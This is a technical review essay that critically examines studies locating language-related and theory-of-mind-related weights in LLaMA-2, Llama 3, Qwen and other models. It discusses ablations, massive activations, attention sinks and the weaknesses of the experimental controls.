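Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 separately on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, with 100,000 text samples per language. They then compared every weight with its original value. About 1% of the weights changed by no more than 3% in any of the six languages, while 16% changed by at least 5% in all of them. They reasoned that the model had already learned the basic rules of language in pre-training, so the weights that hold those rules should change little during fine-tuning.

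Perturbing the 1% of weights that had changed least raised the 7B model's perplexity on Chinese text from the messaging app WeChat to about 71,000. The perplexity stayed below 7 when the perturbed weights were a random 1% or the 1% that had changed most.

Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, used the same six languages but a different rule for selecting weights. They summed each weight's first-order score over the training on all six languages, then selected the weights with the highest totals in each matrix.

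Both rules favour large weights. Adam moves most weights by roughly similar amounts. Suppose it moves every weight by 0.001. A weight of 0.1 then changes by 1% and a weight of 0.005 by 20%, and only weights above about 0.033 stay within the 3% limit. The first-order score multiplies the gradient by the weight, so among weights with equal gradients, the largest rank first. The agreement between the two versions is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Removing the largest weights would show how much of the effect comes from size alone, but neither version reports that control.

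The weights at the other end of the two rankings behave as small weights would. When Zhang and colleagues zeroed the lowest-scoring 3%, Arabic perplexity went from 6.771 to 6.772, and setting a near-zero weight to zero should change very little. When Zhao and colleagues perturbed the 5% of weights with the largest relative change, perplexity rose to 28, more than double the 12.5 for a random 5%. In the 2024 paper, perturbing means re-initialising at random. If it meant the same in 2023, Zhao and colleagues replaced near-zero weights with random numbers, which adds noise.

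### Removing the region

Zhang and colleagues set the selected weights to zero and measured perplexity in 30 languages. They left the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, untouched. The intact 7B model has a perplexity of 6.8 on Arabic. After removal it was:

| Share of weights removed | Highest scores | Random | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67,579,496 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 3% | 127,208 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
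| 5% | 112,505 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

Removing the top 3% of weights raised perplexity above 16,000 in all 30 languages and both model sizes, although only six of the languages were used to select the weights. Scoring the weights on 10,000 samples per language instead of 100,000 gave much the same result.

LLaMA-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The damaged model does worse than that, with a perplexity of 127,000. Perplexities this high are no longer a reliable measure of damage, since removing 5% gives a far lower perplexity than removing 1%, although the 5% includes the 1%. All of these figures are best read only as signs that the model has collapsed.

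The experiment is good evidence that a small set of weights is indispensable, but it gives little reason to think those weights are specifically linguistic. A model this badly damaged would fail any test, and Zhang and colleagues tested the core region only on text prediction.

### Lines in the heat maps

Zhang and colleagues coloured each point in their heat maps, as Wang and colleagues did, by the share of top-5% weights in the 3 × 3 square around it. If the selected weights were scattered at random, the average point would score 0.05 and fewer than one in a hundred would reach a third. Every point along a fully selected row scores at least a third, because three of the nine weights in its square lie on the row. This makes lines easier to see, but it also makes them look thicker, since the rows directly above and below score a third even if none of their own weights are selected. Zhang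 and colleagues saw clear rows and columns in both the attention and the feed-forward matrices, but they did not report what share of the region lies in them.

An appendix to the paper assigns the columns of the query, key and value matrices, and the rows of the attention output matrix, to attention heads. In the paper's notation, rows are therefore inputs and columns are outputs, the reverse of the y = Wx convention. This means "Attn.o (row), Attn.k/q/v (column)" refers to a set of head dimensions, and "FFN.down (column)" refers to a set of residual-stream dimensions. The ablation results below fit this reading and would be hard to explain under the y = Wx convention.

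### Removing whole dimensions

To test whether the lines matter, Zhang and colleagues removed whole dimensions from each matrix, choosing those with the most top-scoring weights. In the main version, they removed head dimensions from the attention matrices and residual-stream dimensions from the down matrix. Removing one dimension per matrix raised the 7B model's perplexity from about 6.4 to 848, and removing three raised it to about 73,000. Removing ten random dimensions raised it only to 6.5. The 13B model's perplexity was 5,218 after removing one dimension, about 37,000 after removing three, and 7.0 after removing ten random ones.

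The random control also consists of whole dimensions, so the comparison is fair. Ten dimensions are about 0.25% of a 4,096-wide matrix, so changing a very small part of the model is enough to break it if the right dimensions are chosen. Dimensions chosen by the 2023 rule did less harm. Perturbing one of them per matrix gave the 7B model a perplexity of 15, and perturbing ten gave the 13B model a perplexity of 227. Part of the gap may come from the difference between perturbing and zeroing.

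Some dimensions matter far more than others. In the 13B model, both papers single out two of the 5,120 residual-stream dimensions, 2,100 and 4,743. The researchers perturbed one dimension at a time in every layer, in the two matrices that write to the residual stream. Perturbing dimension 2,100 or 4,743 did much more damage than perturbing any of the next three on the list, and perturbing 2,800 or 4,200, which were picked at random, did almost none.

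Sun and colleagues found the 13B model's massive activations in the same two dimensions. When they set these activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they set them to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 4.88. Since the activations can be the same for every text, they carry no information about any particular one. Removing them still destroys the model's language ability, so the collapse after dimension 2,100 is removed does not show that language is stored there.

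### A single normalisation weight

Zhao and colleagues changed one of the model's 13 billion weights, the learned factor that the second layer applies to dimension 2,100 when it rescales its input for attention. Resetting this factor to 1, its value before training, raised perplexity on Chinese from 5.865 to 83,224. Multiplying it by ten raised perplexity to 4,363, and multiplying it by four raised it to 258. After the fourfold change, the model completed "Fudan University is located in" with strings of near-words such as "tet tet at tete". The same changes to the factor for dimension 2,800 or 4,200 had no visible effect.

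Multiplying one weight of this kind by ten is equivalent to multiplying all of column 2,100 by ten in that layer's query, key and value matrices, a total of 15,360 weights in the 13B model. The figures also suggest that the model learned to scale this dimension down. If the damage grows with the weight's size, then a value of 1 must be more than ten times the trained value, which would put the trained value below 0.1. The experiment damages the model by scaling this dimension back up too far, without removing any linguistic knowledge.

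The weight's position also matters. When Zhao and colleagues made the same two changes one layer earlier, perplexity was 5.866 both times. Sun and colleagues report that the massive activations in this model appear at layer 4, after the altered weight has acted. The change may disturb the steps that build these activations, though neither group traced this.

Tiny changes can also make models other than LLaMA-2 collapse. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) made 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters collapse, in some cases by silencing as few as three neurons. Most of the critical neurons were in the feed-forward down matrices. Their search needed only one 30-token passage from Wikipedia, and it returned the same neurons for any text longer than about ten tokens. Neurons that are critical on every text are part of the model's general machinery, and this kind of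 search can't link them to a particular skill.

### Sparing the outlier dimensions

To check whether two outlier dimensions accounted for the whole collapse, Zhang and colleagues repeated the removals without touching any entry in those dimensions, which they took to be 2,100 and 4,743 in the 13B model and 1,512 and 2,533 in the 7B model. The table gives the perplexity after removing ten dimensions per matrix. The intact models have perplexities of about 6.4 (7B) and 5.9 (13B).

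| Dimensions removed | 7B | 7B, outliers spared | 13B | 13B, outliers spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head dimensions in attention, residual-stream dimensions in the down matrix | 62,760 | 73,425 | 62,580 | 513,998 |
| Head dimensions in attention | 875 | 861 | 119 | 121 |
| Residual-stream dimensions in attention | 68,170 | 431,318 | 5,841 | 2,675 |
| Residual-stream dimensions in the feed-forward block | 239,016 | 17 | 524,868 | 45 |

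(For the first 13B figure, another table in the paper has 465,740. Either number means collapse.)

In the feed-forward block, damage to the outlier dimensions causes nearly all of the loss in performance. Leaving two of them intact lowers the 13B model's perplexity from about 525,000 to 45. At 45, the model is still badly impaired, but it predicts text far better than chance.

For the head dimensions, the result is nearly the same with the outliers (119) as without them (121), as expected if the removed lines are head dimensions. A head dimension is a line of 5,120 weights in each attention matrix, one for every residual-stream dimension, so sparing the outliers leaves only two of those weights in place. If the removed lines were residual-stream dimensions, sparing the outliers should have made a large difference, as it did in the feed-forward block.

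Zhang and colleagues conclude that dimensions other than the outliers are also critical, and the evidence supports this for attention. Altering ten random head dimensions leaves the 13B model's perplexity at 6.0, while altering the chosen ones raises it to about 120, so the damage depends on which dimensions are altered. The chosen dimensions lie mostly in a few heads, but the experiment doesn't show what those heads do.

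The first row of the table also supports their view that the parts of the region depend on each other. In the 13B model with the outliers left in place, removing only the head dimensions multiplied perplexity by about 21, and removing only the feed-forward dimensions multiplied it by about 8. If the two increases in loss added up, removing both would give a perplexity of around 940. The combined removal gave 514,000, even though it left the gate and up matrices intact. Scores that assess one weight at a time can't predict this interaction.

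The 7B results need some caution because Zhang and colleagues protected only one of the two dimensions, 1,415 and 2,533, that contain the model's massive activations. This may be why sparing the outliers did nothing to prevent the collapse when they removed residual-stream dimensions from the model's attention matrices.

### Regions for single languages

The same paper contains a much better test of specificity. Zhang and colleagues took the top 1% of weights for each of the six languages separately. From each set they then removed every weight that was also in the top or bottom 1% for any of the other five:

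region of language *l* = top 1% for *l* − (top and bottom 1% for the other five)

The subtraction takes out the stripes that any text would produce, because the weights in them appear in all six sets.

Removing one of these regions from the 7B model had the following effects on perplexity, out of 11 languages tested:

| Region removed | The language itself | Other languages most affected |
|---|---|---|
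| Arabic | 6.8 → 135.0 | Persian 6.5 → 43.4 |
| Spanish | 17.1 → 64.5 | Italian 14.9 → 27.0; Portuguese 15.3 → 26.9 |
| Russian | 12.1 → 41.4 | Ukrainian 9.4 → 22.6 |
| Vietnamese | 5.8 → 27.8 | none by more than 12% |
| Korean | 5.0 → 13.1 | Japanese 10.9 → 15.1 |
| Chinese | 8.6 → 12.1 | Japanese 10.9 → 12.9 |

When Zhang and colleagues removed the Russian region, the damage was selective and the model still worked. Perplexity in the nine languages other than Russian and Ukrainian rose by less than 10%, compared with up to 6% in these languages when a random 1% of the model is removed.

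An ability that fails first when a model is damaged may just be the most fragile one. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways and tested them on 16 tasks. On tasks with short answers, abilities failed in nearly the same order under four kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90, and pruning and quantisation largely followed that order. But fragility can't explain the language results. If Arabic were merely the most fragile language, removing any of the six regions would harm it most, but removing each region did the most harm to that region's own language.

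The damage to Persian suggests that part of the Arabic region deals with letters, because Persian uses the Arabic script but is not related to Arabic by descent. A shared script doesn't explain all the side effects, though, because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and barely suffers when the Spanish region is removed (5.8 to 6.1). Japanese and Korean use different scripts but have similar grammar, so grammar may matter too. Zhang and colleagues mention both shared letters and shared sentence structure, and the data fit a mixture of the two.

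On heat maps of the query matrix, the Arabic and Vietnamese regions lie along different head dimensions. That makes sense, because the subtraction removes the outlier stripes, which run along residual-stream dimensions. The maps suggest that Arabic and Vietnamese text depend on partly different head dimensions. The removal can't show whether the heads store something about a language or only handle its tokens at some intermediate step.

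### The Arabic exam

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on ArabicMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in Arabic. They left out the questions whose correct answer is A. The intact model scored 25.6% on the rest. It scored 1.5% without the Arabic region and 26.7% without the Vietnamese region.

The fall from 25.6% to 1.5% is weak evidence that the model lost knowledge of Arabic. Guessing evenly among four options would score about 25%, so the intact model had hardly any measurable competence to lose. Instead, the model began to favor option A more strongly. The average probability it gave to A rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and a model that nearly always answers A will score close to zero on a test where A is never right.

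Drifts of this kind are common in damaged models. Wang and Bagci found that yes/no answers moved towards the more common answer, and that a wrong capital city was usually a more frequent word than the right one. However, the Vietnamese control shows that the drift in Arabic depends on which region is removed. On MMLU, the English exam, both removals lowered accuracy by about the same amount, from 42.5% to 39.3% without the Arabic region and to 39.7% without the Vietnamese one.

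A simpler demonstration is more convincing. The model without its Arabic region continued the prompt "There are 365 days in a year and 12" sensibly in English and Chinese but produced nonsense in Arabic.

Zhao and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a model stores knowledge in a different place from its language ability. They compared LLaMA-7B with two versions trained on a further 30 billion and 100 billion tokens of Chinese. The extra training greatly improved the models' Chinese, but their scores on three exam collections, including the Chinese exam C-Eval, stayed almost the same. This is evidence that fluency can improve without knowledge improving too. However, they didn't test the effect of removing weights, so the comparison can't show where the model stores either one.

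### Retraining after removal

Zhang and colleagues probed what was in the core region by damaging the 7B model and letting it recover. They zeroed the top 1% of its weights and then trained it on Chinese text from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. In one version the zeroed weights could change again, and in the other they stayed at zero. They tested both versions on Chinese from WeChat and on English web text. For comparison, a model without its lowest-scoring 1%, which is practically intact, starts at 6.5 in Chinese and 14.0 in English.

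| Chinese training samples | Chinese, weights free | English, weights free | Chinese, weights held at zero | English, weights held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 | 254,772,480 | 4,244,070 |
| 2,000 | 6.1 | 14.4 | 674 | 158,431 |
| 20,000 | 6.6 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 32,506 |
| 200,000 | 5.6 | 449 | 6.2 | 5,302 |

With the weights free to change, training on 2,000 Chinese samples restored both Chinese and English. The model can't learn English vocabulary or grammar from Chinese text, so its English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights. Zhang and colleagues read the recovery as a sign that the region encodes competence common to many languages, but that seems wrong if "encodes" means that the knowledge is stored there. The model had lost something that the other weights need to work and that a little text in any language can restore, such as the right scale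 for a few dimensions. One would expect the model to respond the same way to losing its massive activations.

When the weights had to stay at zero during training on Chinese text, the model slowly recovered its Chinese but never its English. The region may be necessary for English, but the training on Chinese could also explain much of the loss. Some of the loss is ordinary forgetting, since the practically intact model also reached an English perplexity of 488 after 200,000 Chinese samples. The model with the zeroed weights ended about ten times higher, and the gap was wider at 50,000 samples (12,455 against 29). That model had to learn a new way to do whatever the region did from Chinese text alone, and the large changes this required could have overwritten much of its English.

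Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with the weights that change least. After they perturbed 5% of the model, training on 2,000 samples brought Chinese back to 6.3 and English to 13.9, as long as the perturbed weights could be updated.

### Freezing the region

If damage to the region harms every language, protecting it during further training might reduce forgetting. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model on 100,000 Arabic sentences, once updating all the weights and once with the top 5% frozen. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, both versions learned Arabic equally well, with perplexities of 3.57 and 3.56 respectively. With the region frozen, perplexity was much lower on Chinese (91 against 563) and slightly lower on English (18.8 against 20.6). At a tenth of the learning rate, the two methods hardly differed.

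The benefit for Chinese is large, though a perplexity of 91 is still more than ten times that of the intact model. The result is weak evidence about storage. It shows that changing these weights harms other languages, which the removals had already shown, and changing a weight that only sets the scale of a dimension would do just as much harm. Freezing any 5% of a model also limits how much training can change it, so the experiment needs a control with a random 5% frozen, and Zhang and colleagues report none.

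In the earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues defined the core region as the weights that barely change in fine-tuning, which is in some tension with Zhang and colleagues' claim that large shifts in the core region cause forgetting. Both can be true, since a large weight can change by only 2% and still move further than most others. But nobody has measured how far the weights of the 2024 region move.

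### Lesions compared with brain recordings

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, extended the method to six models from three families, LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on English, Chinese and French books, among them *Jane Eyre*, *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Les Misérables*. Their score for a weight multiplies its size by the sum of its absolute gradients over all training steps:

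I(w) = |w| · Σₜ |gₜ|

To find the shared core, they added the scores for the three languages and took the top 1% in each component of each layer. Zeroing this core in Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so the collapse is not specific to LLaMA-2.

For the language-specific sets they used ranks. Each weight gets a percentile P in each language, and its score for language A is

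S = P(A) − max(P(B), P(C))

Unlike the Fudan subtraction, the rank-based rule can select weights of only middling importance to a language. Suppose one weight is at the 70th percentile for French and the 20th for the other two languages, and another is at the 99.9th for French and the 90th for the others. The first scores 0.5 and the second about 0.1, so the first ranks higher even though French depends heavily on the second. The Fudan rule would never select the first weight, because it requires a place in the top 1%. The rank-based sets therefore do milder damage partly because of how they are built.

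Cui and colleagues judged the damage by how well a model's internal vectors predict brain activity. The recordings came from 112 people who spent about 100 minutes in a scanner listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. The researchers averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each two-second scan and shifted them by four seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow. They then fitted a linear model to predict activity at each point in the cortex, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity on a part of the story not used for fitting.

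Zeroing the shared core reduced this correlation by 60% on average, most clearly in the temporal and frontal areas that respond to language. Cui and colleagues included a control with random weights removed, but they acknowledge that the model's general collapse could explain part of the drop. This is a serious objection, because a model with a perplexity in the millions produces distorted vectors that will predict brain activity badly whatever the removed weights did. They propose comparing lesions that harm text prediction equally, which would control for this.

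The language-specific lesions are more informative, because the models kept working. In Mistral-8B, each lesion reduced how well the model predicted brain activity most in native speakers of the matching language. The English lesion also affected prediction for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected prediction for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers. This resembles the Fudan finding that performance in related languages drops together, and it comes from different models, a different selection rule and a different measure. The positions of the language-specific weights also agree with the Fudan results, lying in distinct rows in the attention matrices and more spread out in the feed-forward matrices.

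The effects were smaller than those of the core lesion, but it is hard to say by how much. To combine the six models, Cui and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing languages, so the combined maps show where one language's lesion has a larger effect than the others', but not how large any of the effects are.

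## Theory-of-mind weights in the query and key matrices

Removing 1% of LLaMA-2's weights destroyed its ability to produce language. Wu and colleagues looked for much smaller sets of weights that one social skill, theory of mind, depends on, and overwrote at most 50 weights in every million. Scores on a theory-of-mind test fell by at least 6 points in 13 of the 14 models with rotary position embedding, and the models could still predict ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trace the effect to the query and key matrices, where they think the damage weakens attention to the first token of the text.

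### False-belief stories

Psychologists test theory of mind with stories in which a character believes something false. Wu gives a short example in *Sparsity and Scaling*, a later talk about this work. Alice and Bob are in the living room, and a pen is on the table. Alice leaves, and Bob moves the pen to a box. Where does Alice think the pen is? The right answer is "on the table", but anyone who considers only where the pen actually is will say "in the box".

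The models took a test by Michal Kosinski that contains two kinds of story. In "unexpected transfer" stories, someone moves an object while its owner is away. In "unexpected contents" stories, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model completes one sentence about the facts and another about what the character believes.

Each kind of story also has three control versions in which the character's belief is true. The owner may see the object move, hear about it later, or come back to find it in the same place. Sam may open the bag, learn from someone else what is in it, or find a bag with a correct label. A model that had lost only its ability to track other people's beliefs, and always reported the facts, would still pass these controls.

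Wu and colleagues average eight scores into one theory-of-mind score, and six of the eight are controls. A fall in the average therefore doesn't show that a model has become worse at tracking false beliefs.

It is also unclear how much theory of mind the test requires. Replying to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that his controls exclude simple rules of thumb, but they want tests that also exclude other explanations, such as associative learning.

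### Selecting the weights

Wu and colleagues wrote their own stories with the same structure as the test. They computed diagonal Fisher scores from the loss on the last token of each sample, where the answer is. They then scored the weights again on C4 web text, this time using the loss at every token. In each matrix, they subtracted the web-text mask from the story mask and overwrote the weights that remained with the mean of the others. (Studies of mathematics subtract general weights in a similar way.)

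The researchers tried 25 mask sizes, from 2 to 50 weights per million, and reported the size that lowered each model's theory-of-mind score the most. Reporting the lowest of 25 scores exaggerates the effect, since some scores will be low by chance. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because overwriting the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

The subtraction protects very few weights. A mask of 30 per million contains about 503 of the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and the web-text mask is the same size. A weight that ranks 600th for web text and 400th for the stories would therefore count as specific to theory of mind.

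The stories and the web text also differ in more than their subject. To complete a story, the model has to find the right word earlier in the text, but it can predict many tokens of web text from the few words before them. So weights that help the model look things up will score higher on the stories and remain after the subtraction, whether or not they have anything to do with beliefs. The stories used for scoring also include true-belief controls, so the scores don't distinguish tracking a false belief from following a story.

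### Results for 15 models

The table shows each model's average theory-of-mind score (in per cent) and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, before and after the overwriting. "Instruct" models have had extra training to follow instructions. The two DeepSeek models are a Llama and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model.

| Model | Mask size (weights per million) | Theory of mind | Perplexity |
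|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 | 60.8 → 51.7 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60.6 → 50.9 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | 64.9 → 47.9 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44 | 51.7 → 39.6 | 9.77 → 10.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50 | 56.6 → 40.2 | 13.18 → 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 50.6 → 42.9 | 7.82 → 7.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12 | 60.4 → 51.1 | 11.06 → 11.44 |
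| Qwen2-7B | 30 | 64.7 → 47.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 34 | 58.9 → 43.8 | 7.60 → 8.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 66.9 → 43.4 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 38.3 → 38.1 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 55.0 → 48.8 | 13.15 → 14.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26 | 50.4 → 42.6 | 25.06 → 28.30 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini (no rotary embedding) | 4 | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

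These are large effects for so few weights. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mask covers at most 34 weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, yet the score falls by 9 points and perplexity doesn't rise.

When false and true beliefs are scored separately, however, both scores fell by about a fifth. Across the 14 rotary models, the average false-belief score fell from 40.9% to 32.2%, and the average score on the true-belief controls fell from 62.7% to 50.0%. In nine of the 14 models, the controls lost more points than the false-belief stories. If the overwriting had removed only the ability to track beliefs, the control scores should have stayed about the same.

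Llama-3-8B fits the claim best. Its false-belief scores fell from 66% to 32% on unexpected contents and from 48% to 20% on unexpected transfer, while its control scores fell by less than 7 points on average. But its perplexity rose by 21%, the largest increase in the table, so the damage extended beyond theory of mind. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose by only 3%, but the false-belief scores also changed little (68.5% to 67% and 46% to 39%), and most of the loss was in the control scores.

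The average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hides large changes in opposite directions. Its score on unexpected contents rose from 18.5% to 54.5% when Sam had a false belief and fell from 77% to 40% when someone had told Sam what was in the bag. The label matches Sam's belief only in the first version, so the damaged model probably gave the label's contents as its answer more often in both. This looks more like a change in the model's preferred answer than a lost skill, as does the drift towards answer A on the Arabic exam.

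Jamba's theory-of-mind score went up at every mask size. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect depends on rotary embedding, which Jamba doesn't use. But Jamba also combines attention with Mamba, a different type of layer, so a single comparison can't show which difference matters.

### The rank of a mask

Wu and colleagues describe the sensitive weights as "extremely low-rank" and give a number to support this. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning none of them is a combination of the others. A mask whose 1s all lie in a single column has rank 1, however many 1s there are, because its non-zero rows are identical. If no two 1s share a row or column, the rank equals the number of 1s.

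For Llama-3-8B, the average mask rank is 21.7 in the query matrices and 10.5 in the key matrices. At 30 weights per million, a 4,096 × 4,096 query mask contains at most

4,096 × 4,096 × 0.00003 ≈ 503

ones. If these were scattered at random, only about 60 pairs of them would share a row or a column. Each overlap lowers the rank by at most one, so the rank would be about 450. A key matrix in this model has 1,024 rows, so its mask contains at most 126 ones, and scattering them would give a rank of about 117. The measured ranks are lower by a factor of 21 for queries and 11 for keys.

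Wu and colleagues don't report how many weights remain after the subtraction. If only 22 scattered weights remained in a query matrix, the rank would be 22 even without any alignment. But they also divide the rank by the number of rows (or columns) that contain at least one selected weight. This ratio would be close to 1 for scattered weights, and it is 0.58 for queries and 0.69 for keys. That largely rules out scattered weights and shows that the selected weights in these matrices line up. The evidence is weaker for the value matrices, which have a rank of 7 and a ratio of 0.85.

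This is better evidence of alignment than a heat map, but the low rank is a property of the mask and is weak evidence about theory of mind. Gradient-based scores produce lines on any text. In the 4 × 4 example used earlier to explain stripes, the top seven entries filled one row and one column, which gives a mask of rank 2 without any task. Scoring only the last token makes lines even more likely. In the last layer, only the final token's query can affect that token's loss, so each story's gradient for the query matrix is a single outer product, and its largest entries are where large row and column factors meet.

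Jamba's masks have even lower ranks at the same mask size, 11.0 for queries and 7.8 for keys, but overwriting its selected weights did not reduce its theory-of-mind performance. So a low mask rank doesn't predict whether the weights matter for the task.

### Attention sinks

The proposed mechanism depends on attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that draw attention regardless of the text's content. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In 64-token Wikipedia passages, 93% of heads in LLaMA-2-7B and 82% in Qwen2-7B did so, even though the passages began with an ordinary word instead of the usual start marker.

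Sinks seem to limit how much tokens mix. Each attention layer averages information from different tokens, so after dozens of layers their vectors could become too similar. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help prevent this because attention to the first token doesn't mix the others. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* attributes this effect to sinks and massive activations acting together.

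Kiya and colleagues tested where sinks come from. First they gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. This should have weakened the sink if the rotation created it, but the share of heads in LLaMA-2-7B with a sink fell only from 93.1% to 92.7%. They then changed the 16th token so that it could attend only to itself, as the first token always does. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from under 1% to 84%. The same change produced sinks in all five models they tested, though the effect was much weaker in Mistral-7B.

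They think the cause is that the first token's attention output contains only its own value vector. To test this, they fed the models a single token repeated 64 times, so every position received an unmixed value even though attention was spread out. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations then appeared at every position. When the researchers inserted a different token, the massive activations appeared only before it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently, and the other two only for some tokens.

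The start marker can also act as a sink by itself. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to the 16th position in LLaMA-2-7B, it acted as a sink there in 76% of heads, and 92% of heads still had a sink at the first position.

### From overwritten weights to a weaker sink

Wu and colleagues begin their explanation with the slow rotary pairs, where the largest values in the queries and keys occur. The selected weights cluster at nearly the same frequencies. In the layer 2 query matrix of Llama-3-8B, for example, both the selected weights and the largest values are concentrated around pairs 39 and 40 of 64. Overwriting those weights therefore changes the largest components of the queries and keys.

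Overwriting the weights changes the angles between queries and keys. An attention head scores a token by the dot product of query and key, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Queries form an angle of about 66° with the first token's key and are close to perpendicular to the other keys, so the first token gets a high score. After the overwriting, the angle to the first key grows to 69°, its score falls, and some of the attention moves to other tokens. Wu and colleagues argue that the heads then collect the wrong information, which makes the model worse at understanding text and at theory of mind.

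They counted a sink as shifted if its attention changed by more than 0.01, and found shifts in over 30% of the sinks in layer 10. That threshold is low, since a drop from 0.60 to 0.58 would count. On the opening of *The Waste Land*, attention in one first-layer head moved from words such as "the" and "of" to commas. They treat this as an error, but *Attention Sinks*, a study of what sinks do, lists punctuation among the common sinks, so the head may have moved its spare attention to another sink.

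Wu and colleagues also report the average lengths of the vectors, which makes a rough estimate of the effect possible. In a head with 128 dimensions, the score is

|q| · |k| · cos(angle) / √128

| | Before overwriting | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 12.95 × 4.22 × cos 66.46° / 11.3 = 1.93 | 12.76 × 3.91 × cos 69.22° / 11.3 = 1.56 |
| Other tokens | 12.95 × 22.48 × cos 96.81° / 11.3 = −3.05 | 12.76 × 22.19 × cos 95.20° / 11.3 = −2.27 |

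In a text of 100 tokens where every token but the first had the average score, the first token's share of attention would fall from 60% to 32%. This is a sizeable change, but the averages come only from positions where the sink had shifted, so the typical effect must be smaller.

The estimate also suggests that Wu and colleagues overemphasize the first token, because more of the effect comes from the other tokens. If the first token's score alone had changed, its share would have fallen only to 51%. The other tokens' keys are more than five times as long as the first token's, so a small change of angle affects their scores more.

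### Position or content

Wu and colleagues call this damage to positional encoding. In their measurements, rotation slightly increases the angle between the query and the first key, from 66.35° to 66.46°, although they write that rotation reduces the angle and that the overwriting undoes this. The overwriting then adds 2.8°. That is 25 times the change from rotation, but only because rotation barely changed the angle, which left hardly any positional effect to undo.

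The rotation frequencies are another reason for doubt. At Llama 3's rotation speeds, pairs 39 and 40 turn by about 2° over 100 tokens, roughly the length of a test story, so they can barely encode whether one word came before another. Fast pairs can encode word order, but the selected weights are concentrated elsewhere.

In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) suspect that slow pairs carry meaning rather than position. In one head of Google's Gemma 7B, a token that follows an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and every other token attends to the start marker. They believe a band of slow frequencies maintains this default attention to the start marker. They also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with and without rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly better without the rotation (4.441 against 4.463),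 which suggests that the model doesn't need those pairs to track position.

Kiya and colleagues' result fits this view. In their 64-token passages, changing the position of the first key rotates LLaMA-2's slowest pairs, which never complete a full turn, by less than 6°, so a sink built from those pairs would remain after the change. Jonasson, who used no theory-of-mind data, found that such pairs make up 28% of the rotary pairs in LLaMA-2-7B's keys but 95% of the unusually large ones. One such pair helps produce the sinks in the Phi-1 head described earlier. Dettmers and colleagues also found that the slow rotary rows stood out on plain web text.

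So the overwriting probably damaged slow rotary pairs and the attention sinks that depend on them. But "positional" is a misleading name for that mechanism, and the mechanism is not specific to beliefs.

### Damage to other abilities

In Wu and colleagues' own tests, other abilities suffered as well. They asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens, and most of the damaged models did much worse, especially on long passages. They describe this as a loss of "contextual localization", the ability to find where things are in the text. But they measured the share of the original tokens that appear anywhere in the reply, so a scrambled copy would get full marks. The test shows that the models lost some of the passage's content, but not whether they also lost track of its order.

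Worse copying may be one reason the models failed on the stories, because both tasks require retrieving a word from the text. However, Jamba copied long passages poorly even with its weights intact and still scored about 62% on theory of mind, so good copying isn't always necessary.

Most models also lost accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores fell most in business ethics, and they fell more in moral scenarios and logical fallacies than in other subjects. Scores in global facts and high-school mathematics fell less or improved. Wu and colleagues link the subjects with the largest drops to theory of mind. They also suggest that the weights may have more to do with short-term memory, because the models could still recall facts.

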